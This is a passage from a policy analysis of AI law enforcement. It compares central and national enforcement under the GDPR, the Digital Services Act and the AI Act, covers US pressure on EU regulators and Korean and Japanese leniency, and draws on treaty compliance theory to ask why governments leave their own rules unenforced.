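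It is less clear why the ECB succeeded. One version of the study credits the ECB's larger and better resources, and rules out a change in incentives. Another, *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risktaking*, points to the quality of each country's institutions and the importance of each bank to the financial system. A central AI regulator with few staff will not repeat the ECB's success if that success came from having more and better staff, but it might if the ECB succeeded because it cared less about local jobs.

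### How the one-stop shop works

The GDPR takes a middle course, with one national authority acting for everyone. For example, a woman in Vienna might complain about a social network whose main European establishment is in Dublin.

1. The Austrian authority passes her complaint to the Irish one, which becomes the lead authority.
2. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
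3. They have four weeks to object. The Irish authority can revise its draft or stand by it.
4. If it stands by the draft, the European Data Protection Board, on which every national authority has a vote, settles the disputed points, normally by a two-thirds majority.
5. The Irish authority issues a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

IAPP's *EU lawmakers announce deal on cross-border GDPR enforcement procedures* explains that the GDPR's system for cross-border cases is meant to streamline their supervision. The system concentrated these cases in Ireland because many technology companies had already put their European headquarters there for the low corporate tax and English-speaking workforce. Of the 28 services on the European Commission's list of the largest online platforms and search engines in November 2026, 17 belonged to companies established in Ireland, six to companies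 in the Netherlands, one to a company in Germany, and none to companies in France or Italy.

The board has overruled Ireland several times, usually to raise a fine.

| Company and year | What Ireland proposed | What it imposed after the board's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30m to €50m | €225m |
| Meta's data transfers, 2023 | No fine | €1.2bn |

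The board has also changed legal conclusions. Ireland had accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for personalised advertising. The board rejected this in December 2022, and Ireland then fined Meta €390 million. The board also told Ireland to investigate Meta further. Ireland argued in the EU's General Court that the board had no power to order an investigation, and lost in January 2025. These rulings made Ireland's decisions stricter, but companies have still paid very little of the fines.

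Other authorities have also acted without Ireland. In 2019 France was able to fine Google €50 million directly because Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about users' data, so Google had no lead authority. France later fined Google and Amazon over cookies under a separate EU law that has no one-stop shop. In July 2023 Norway used the GDPR's emergency procedure, which lets any authority act on its own territory for up to three months. It banned Meta from targeting Norwegians with advertising based on their behaviour unless they consented, and fined the company a million kroner (about €90,000) a day. In October the board ordered Ireland to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area, and Meta began asking Europeans to choose between consenting and paying for a version without advertising. But when Hamburg used the same procedure against WhatsApp in 2021, the board refused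 to extend Hamburg's order.

The Norwegian case suggests that a small authority can start a change across Europe if it persuades the others. The process took more than five years from the first complaints, which the Austrian group noyb filed on the day the GDPR began to apply.

McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes such delays partly to differences between national procedures. A new regulation, in force since January 2026, sets common procedures. According to Sheppard Mullin's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement* (2026), authorities will have to decide quickly whether a complaint is admissible and promptly send cross-border complaints to the lead authority. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in the most complex cases. The authorities will also share an electronic file, which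 should let them raise objections earlier.

The regulation covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, as Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* notes, so it won't speed up current ones. It also leaves the lead authority in charge and doesn't shorten appeals.

### The Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission supervises "very large" platforms, which are those used every month by at least 45 million people, or about 10% of the EU's population (Peers, 2026). The Commission alone enforces these platforms' duty to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. It shares enforcement of their other duties with the member states, whose "digital services coordinators" also supervise smaller services.

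By 6 November 2026 the Commission had opened formal proceedings over 12 of the 28 services and fined three companies.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Fine | Time taken | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120m, December 2025 | 24 months | Commission accepted its action plan in July 2026 |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200m, May 2026 | 19 months | Commission accepted its action plan in October 2026 |
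| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550m, July 2026 | 28 months | No action plan accepted yet |

X's case concerned its blue check marks, among other things, while AliExpress had failed to stop the sale of counterfeit and unsafe products, according to Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026). The Commission has also closed some cases without a fine by making a company's promises binding. In one such case, TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, less than four months after the Commission opened proceedings.

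The Commission has been faster than Ireland on the biggest cases, and each of its decisions applies in all 27 EU countries. But its speed varies by company. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and, two and a half years later, had published only preliminary findings. In its action plan, X promises to comply, but it is also asking a court to annul the fine.

The states' half of the system has been much less even. They had to name their coordinators by 17 February 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *Digital Services Act Roundup*, 2024). In May 2025 the Commission decided to take five of them to the EU's Court of Justice. Poland had not appointed a coordinator, and Czechia, Cyprus, Portugal and Spain had named one without giving it the necessary powers. None of the five had set penalties. In January 2026 Poland's president vetoed the law that would have filled the gap.

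People in those countries still benefited from the Commission's decisions on X and Temu. But they lacked the local parts of the law, such as a coordinator to receive complaints and certify bodies that settle disputes with platforms. Smaller platforms established there had no effective supervisor, because only the home country can enforce the Act against them. The Commission can sue the country, which takes years, but it can't take over its cases.

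### What moved to the AI Office

The AI Act has a similar split. As passed in 2024, it let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had made both the system and the general-purpose model underneath, but it did not clearly exclude national authorities. The adopted text of the Digital Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it to corporate groups and the largest platforms, with exceptions mostly where a specialised national supervisor already exists.

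| Example | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A chatbot running on its developer's own model | AI Office |
| A chatbot built into one of the largest platforms, such as Grok in X | AI Office |
| A start-up's hiring program that uses another company's model | National authority |
| An employer that uses a model developer's own hiring program | National authority for the employer, AI Office for the developer |
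| A medical device running on its manufacturer's own model | National authority |
| A bank's credit-scoring system running on the bank's own model | National financial supervisor |

ChatGPT qualifies as well, and in August 2026 the Commission also designated it a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission will therefore apply both laws to it.

The AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority over these systems, along with some that resemble those of the Commission's competition inspectors. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a court's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary. The office can order a company to keep documents, make its commitments binding, and charge it up to 5% of its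 average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. It must send the company its preliminary findings before it finds a breach. It is also responsible for the pre-market checks of high-risk systems in its remit that need outside certification, though independent testing bodies will carry them out.

Central enforcement removes the differences between countries for the best-known products, but it creates a new one between competitors. From December 2027, if Google sold a hiring program based on its own model, it would answer to the AI Office, while a Danish start-up selling a similar program based on the same model would answer to a Danish authority. A company could change its enforcer by switching to another company's model. Switching to get a more lenient regulator would be expensive, but the American banking study found that new banks were more common in states with softer examiners,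 so firms do seem to consider how lenient a regulator is.

### The risks of having one enforcer

A single authority evens out enforcement at whatever level it can manage, which may be low. Suppose nine countries each have an independent 10% chance of catching a breach by a company that sells in all of them. The chance that at least one catches it is about 61%, so a central authority would have to be about six times as likely to catch the breach as any one of the nine to match them. If a firm sells only in a country with no working authority, the chance is zero, and any central enforcer would be an improvement. The AI Act centralises enforcement for the first kind of firm and leaves the second to the states, which is the reverse of what would even out detection.

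The argument for central enforcement is that nine weak authorities may all fail for the same reason. If none of them can evaluate an advanced model, nine attempts would be worth little more than one. The AI Office can specialise, but only if it has the staff. Under the amended law it "shall be allocated adequate resources", but this is subject to the normal budget process and guarantees no particular sum. If its small evaluation unit falls behind, the delay affects all 27 countries.

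A central authority is less exposed to local interests, which had the largest effect on American bank examiners, but it faces other pressure. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's challenge to a €120 million fine from the European Commission. The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine* quotes an American official who objected that the Commission was reaching companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That argument is weak in X's case, because X has an Irish subsidiary and reports 115 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission said it would defend the fine.

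A small country would probably find it harder to resist the United States than the Commission does. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and the AI Office is one of its departments. The ECB's supervisors are independent by law, so the AI Office may be less effective than their record suggests. Vergnolle treats the unfinished Grok case as the test, and argues that if the Commission can't act effectively over sexual images of children, it will hardly do better with content whose harm is disputed. If the Commission did yield to US pressure, no national authority could use the AI Act against Grok in its place.

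Distance is another drawback of central enforcement. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), an ECB working paper, lists greater distance from the supervised institutions and less specialised staff as possible drawbacks of central supervision. The ECB reduces the distance by putting national supervisors on the teams that watch each bank. The AI Office can likewise borrow national experts and ask a national authority to carry out an inspection for it, but the law does not require it to do either.

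People can complain to the AI Office directly, though many will go to the authority in their own country first. If a Danish authority suspects that a chatbot supervised by the AI Office breaks the rules, it must send a reasoned request through Denmark's contact point. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, whereas Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in under two weeks.

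## Why do governments leave their own rules unenforced?

If the AI Office takes four months to consider a Danish complaint and then declines to act, it may not have had staff free to do the work, or the Commission may have wanted to avoid a dispute with the company's home government. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside, but they need different remedies. Money and training help a regulator that can't enforce a rule, but they do little when a government doesn't want to enforce it, because the government won't change course until it faces consequences.

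### Two views of why states fall short

In the 1990s, political scientists and lawyers debated a related question, why states break treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states seldom do so on purpose. More often the wording is unclear, the state lacks the means to comply, or the change takes years. They thought it sensible to start by assuming good faith because governments negotiate treaties at length and needn't sign ones that hurt them, and because an official who proposes an open breach has to persuade colleagues who are used to following the rule.

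Governments sometimes fail to carry out rules because they lack the capacity, as happened under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members had to report how much they used of certain chemicals each year, but after four years only about half had reported fully. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries without the knowledge or staff to collect the figures. The treaty's members responded by helping these countries, with some success.

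Chayes and Chayes accept that some governments are exceptions and sign human rights treaties to please an audience, with little intention of keeping them. They also concede that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, so their claim that states act in good faith is an assumption.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied with a story about school orchestras in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has done any harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose which treaties to sign, so a good compliance record with little enforcement may mean only that the treaties required little.

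Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Many well-kept treaties are shallow by this measure. The 1972 nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at the numbers the two sides already had or were building. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

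They also modelled why deep treaties need enforcement. Suppose two countries would charge each other tariffs of 100% without an agreement. Each gains by cheating on a deal to cut tariffs, but the other can respond by suspending the deal. With their numbers, threatening to suspend it for two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut. Even threatening to end it for good can't protect a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the cut gets larger.

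Governments also deliberately breach demanding treaties in ways that neither unclear wording nor poverty explains. Under the naval treaty that the great powers signed after the First World War, Japan built a cruiser 20% heavier than it had announced. There is similar evidence from trade, where governments made retaliation against violators close to automatic as the rules became more demanding. Previously, the accused country could veto it.

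I find the second argument more useful for AI law, though the two are compatible.

Downs and colleagues accept that shallow rules need little enforcement. Requiring a chatbot notice is a shallow rule, since many companies showed one before they had to, while requiring safety testing that delays a product launch is a deep one. If governments get good compliance with the notices in 2026, that will be weak evidence of how they will do with the harder duties.

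### Laws that work only on paper

European labour law shows how differently states can fall short of the same rules. Falkner's *Compliance with EU Social Policies in Old and New Member States* (2010) draws on 102 case studies of how 19 countries carried out EU directives on matters such as working time and discrimination. The research teams read the national laws and interviewed officials, unions and employers. Falkner sorted the countries into four groups. The table's last column adds the Future of Life Institute's June 2026 ratings, described earlier, of which states had both kinds of AI authority in place.

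| Falkner's group | What usually happens | Current EU members | Rated "clear" on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law observance | The state passes the law on time and applies it | Denmark, Finland, Sweden | 2 of 3 |
| Domestic politics | Politicians resist rules they dislike, but officials enforce what passes | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Netherlands, Spain | 0 of 5 |
| Transposition neglect | Officials don't get round to writing the national law | France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal | 0 of 4 |
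| Dead letters | The law passes, but courts and inspectors fail to apply it | Czechia, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia | 4 of 6 |

Judged only by their statutes, the four central European countries in the "dead letters" group would have ranked near the top. They passed 10 of their 12 laws largely on time and essentially correctly, while the 15 older members did so in fewer than a third of cases. But enforcement was weak because labour inspectors concentrated on illegal work and safety, courts were overburdened, and many employees were afraid to complain about an employer.

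The AI ratings fit Falkner's groups surprisingly well. All six countries rated clear in the table come from the two groups that tend to pass laws promptly, and only one of those groups has a record of applying them. If the pattern holds, Hungary's and Slovenia's AI authorities will do less than their ratings suggest. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from 18 countries and from labour law research more than 15 years old. Italy already looks like an exception, because its data protection authority acted against ChatGPT before any other in Europe. Other researchers ran statistical tests on an earlier version, which had three groups and no "dead letters", and found little support for it, though Falkner's team objected that the statistics were poor indicators of compliance.

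East Asian finance after the 1997 crisis offers better evidence of governments choosing not to enforce their own rules. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and rich countries pressed the region to adopt international financial standards. Walter (2004), in *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*, predicted that governments would formally adopt a standard but quietly let firms ignore it when complying was expensive and outsiders couldn't easily check.

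Eight of the ten major East Asian economies published economic statistics in the IMF's format, which is cheap to do and easy to check. None of the ten had fully adopted international accounting standards, which are expensive for firms and hard to check. Pretended compliance went furthest with rules on bank capital, which absorbs a bank's losses. Indonesia's main banks reported an average capital ratio of 19.3% in early 2002, compared with 12.4% for American banks, yet the credit-rating agency Moody's gave the Indonesian banks its lowest grade for financial strength. One Thai bank was solvent under Thailand's rules but would have been insolvent under Singapore's, which would have put its bad loans about five times higher.

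Governments had a serious reason to leave their own rules unenforced. Applying just one American rule on capital would probably have forced Japan to rescue, nationalise or close most of its important banks. Singapore and Hong Kong, whose banks had suffered less in the crisis, set a minimum capital ratio of 12% when the international standard was 8%. Walter concludes that compliance depended on whether a country could afford it, not on whether it was rich or had an independent regulator. The IMF also had a reason to keep quiet, because calling the banks undercapitalised could have started a run on them.

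Walter later called this "mock compliance" in *Governing finance*. More than a decade after the crisis, Carney (2011) still wrote in *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia* that actors in the region "generally feign compliance" with international standards.

The AI duties at the bottom of the earlier ranking meet Walter's two conditions, since they are costly and hard to check. A government could accept superficial risk assessments for years without outsiders noticing. Ignoring missing chatbot notices would be harder because any journalist can count them.

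### Why a government might go easy on AI companies

Some governments want the benefits of having a law more than they want its effects. Copying the GDPR can bring such a benefit, because the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate, though it also considers whether their regulators are effective. The AI Act has no such arrangement. A foreign developer that sells in the EU must meet the Act whatever its own country's law says, so a country gains little market access by copying it. The remaining reasons to copy it are prestige and EU membership. Candidates such as Albania must adopt EU law to join, and the EU has less leverage over them after they join.

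A government may also leave rules unenforced to protect a domestic AI company. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act and proposed self-regulation instead. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter rules. The final Act kept binding duties, and the Commission enforces them, so France can't decide on its own to enforce them less strictly against Mistral. No national authority is publicly known to have dropped an AI case to protect a local firm, but most of these authorities have barely started work.

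Competition for investment is a broader motive. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes governments that give up safeguards because they fear losing an AI race, and argues that they get little in return. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so any lead a country gains by dropping its rules may not last. Even if that is right, governments act on their fear of losing, and companies encourage it. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

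Lax enforcement probably attracts fewer companies under the AI Act than under the GDPR's one-stop shop, because the authority in any country where a company sells a high-risk system can act against that company, wherever it has its headquarters.

### Pressure from Washington

Fear of retaliation by a company's home government is the best-documented motive, because the US government has made its threats in public. Abiri quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". The main American steps against EU digital enforcement since then, and what the Commission did after each, were:

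| Date | What the United States did | What the Commission did next |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign fines and digital rules | Fined Apple €500m and Meta €200m in April under the Digital Markets Act |
| April 2025 | The US mission in Brussels objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published the code in July |
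| August 2025 | Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes and rules | Fined Google €2.95bn for abusing its position in online advertising |
| December 2025 | After the fine on X, the US trade representative named nine European companies, including Mistral, as possible targets, and the State Department barred five Europeans, including a former commissioner, from entering the country | Opened proceedings over Grok in January 2026 |
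| September 2026 | The Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge | Said it would defend the fine |

The Google fine is the clearest case of a decision that changed. The Commission had planned to announce it on 1 September 2025 but did so four days late. According to press reports, the trade commissioner had objected while the EU was waiting for the United States to lower its tariffs on European cars. There is no public evidence that the amount changed.

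The fines on Apple and Meta were each between 0.1% and 0.2% of worldwide turnover, while the law allows up to 10%. Critics saw the low amounts as a concession to Trump. The Commission said they reflected the gravity and duration of the breaches. The duties had applied for only about a year, so the small fines are weak evidence of a concession.

The Digital Services Act fines are also ambiguous. After fining X, the Commission fined Temu and AliExpress, both Chinese-owned, and it has not finished its case against Meta. The Commission could be afraid of Washington, or it could find counterfeit goods easier to prove than the harms it suspects Meta of causing.

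The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which both the US administration and European companies wanted. In July 2025 more than 40 executives, including the heads of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The standards and authorities were also not ready on time, so it is unclear how much American pressure contributed.

Canada's tax on digital services is a clear case outside the EU. Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the new tax on 27 June 2025, and Canada dropped it two days later, the day before companies had to make the first payment. This was a tax and not a safety rule, and Canada depends far more on trade with the United States than the EU does, but the case shows that US trade pressure can lead a government to drop its own measure.

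Threats of retaliation may matter most by preventing cases from starting. When officials quietly decide against an investigation, they leave no record, so the small number of visibly changed decisions probably understates the effect. But Ireland fined Google €403 million in September 2026, when American pressure was at least as strong as the year before. Fear of retaliation evidently doesn't stop every case, even in a small country that depends heavily on American companies.

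### Leniency in the open: South Korea and Japan

Some governments announce that they will enforce their rules leniently and defend this as good policy. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. During that time it planned to investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights, and set up a help desk to advise companies.

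The defence of delaying fines is that companies can't obey rules they don't yet understand. The Korean government finished the detailed rules only shortly before the law took effect. When the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups in late 2025, only about 2% had a compliance plan. Fining the rest would have punished companies more for confusion than for bad conduct. The delay is also not unusually long, since Korean companies will have had two years between the law's publication and the first possible fine, the same time European companies had to prepare for the GDPR.

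Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma that supports a cautious start. Governments that act too early on AI may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A grace period is one compromise, because the duty exists but officials can correct its flaws before penalizing anyone.

Korean civil society groups object that the law does more for the companies that use AI than for the people AI affects, and that the grace period leaves those people with even less protection. A company can also put off complying during the grace year. The maximum fine is about $20,000, so it will do little to deter a large company even after the grace period ends.

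There is little evidence so far about the results. The absence of fines reflects the policy, so it isn't evidence of compliance, and the number of questions to a help desk shows interest at most. The closest evidence comes from a different Korean regulator, the data protection commission, which got DeepSeek to change its data transfers and privacy policy without a fine. But the commission had suspended downloads of the app while DeepSeek made the changes, so DeepSeek was under some pressure to cooperate.

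Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, has no penalties. It requires companies to try to cooperate with the government, and officials can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. Other laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, still apply with their own penalties.

Japan's government wants people and companies there to use more AI. Defenders of its approach argue that guidance is easier to update than a statute and that Japanese companies usually follow it. Critics reply that the Act imposes no consequences on companies that don't follow the guidance, which matters most for foreign companies with less reason to care about official disapproval.

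Two early cases involved foreign companies, and neither settles the argument. In October 2025 Japan's government asked OpenAI not to let its video generator Sora 2 copy Japanese anime and manga characters, but OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control days earlier. In January 2026 Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI, said the government had asked X to improve Grok's safeguards and had not yet received an answer, but X had announced its worldwide restriction two days earlier. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, Japan's law is shallow, so we could learn little from high compliance with it.

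Older evidence from the United States suggests that cooperation works best when backed by the threat of enforcement. Federal workplace safety officials in Maine issued more citations and fines than almost any of their counterparts, yet the state's safety record remained the worst in the country. According to Government Executive's *Winning Compliance* (2000), in 1992 they instead asked the 200 employers with the most injury claims, 45% of the state's total, to set up employee safety teams, survey their own hazards and fix most of them within a year. The magazine calls the programme remarkably successful. It replaced the routine use of fines, but employers who declined to take part could expect an inspection and still risked being fined.

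Rechtschaffen (2000), reviewing American environmental law, concluded that deterrence works and that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions. He also wanted regulators to give companies more help to comply, alongside sanctions. Both accounts favour South Korea's approach over Japan's, if the fines eventually become large enough to deter violations.

### How to tell "cannot" from "will not"

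A natural test is to see what happens when the regulator gets more money. Suppose three countries each double their AI authority's budget from €2 million to €4 million (invented figures), and local and foreign companies break the rules about equally often in all three.

| | Cases against foreign firms, before and after | Cases against local firms, before and after | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
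| Country P | 4, then 8 | 4, then 8 | Too little money |
| Country Q | 4, then 4 | 4, then 4 | Something other than money |
| Country R | 7, then 15 | 1, then 1 | Unwilling to pursue local firms |

Country R provides the clearest evidence, because the same staff with the same skills handle both kinds of case. Country Q is harder to interpret, because its government may not want more cases, may have spent the money on guidance, or may still be training the new inspectors. An observer would need to wait two or three years before drawing a conclusion.

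The test also assumes that the budget is outside the government's control. Walter points out that a government that doesn't want a rule enforced can deliberately underfund the agency, which then can't enforce it. Comparing the AI authority's budget with what the same government gives its telecoms regulator, or spends on subsidies for AI companies, would show whether the government lacks money or is choosing to spend it elsewhere.

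Failure to take steps that need few resources is therefore a sign that a government is unwilling to enforce a rule. Setting penalties takes parliamentary time but no inspectors, so a state that still has no penalties after several years is more likely to be unwilling, or at least uninterested, than unable. Denmark's lack of a supervisor for chatbot notices is a weaker sign, since the bill lapsed because of an election. If the new parliament passes it quickly, the gap was an accident.

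How an authority responds to offers of help can also show why it leaves rules unenforced. A short-staffed authority has good reason to accept experts from another country or the Commission, as many developing countries accepted help with their ozone reports. An authority that refuses such help, or accepts it and still opens no cases, probably has a reason other than a staff shortage. Governments' own explanations are weaker evidence because, as Walter notes, governments under outside pressure benefit from blaming weak agencies, which makes a breach look involuntary.

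The Commission may soon face the same test. If the EU gives the AI Office the staff its critics want, and cases against small developers then move ahead while those against the largest American companies stall, a staff shortage will no longer explain the delay.
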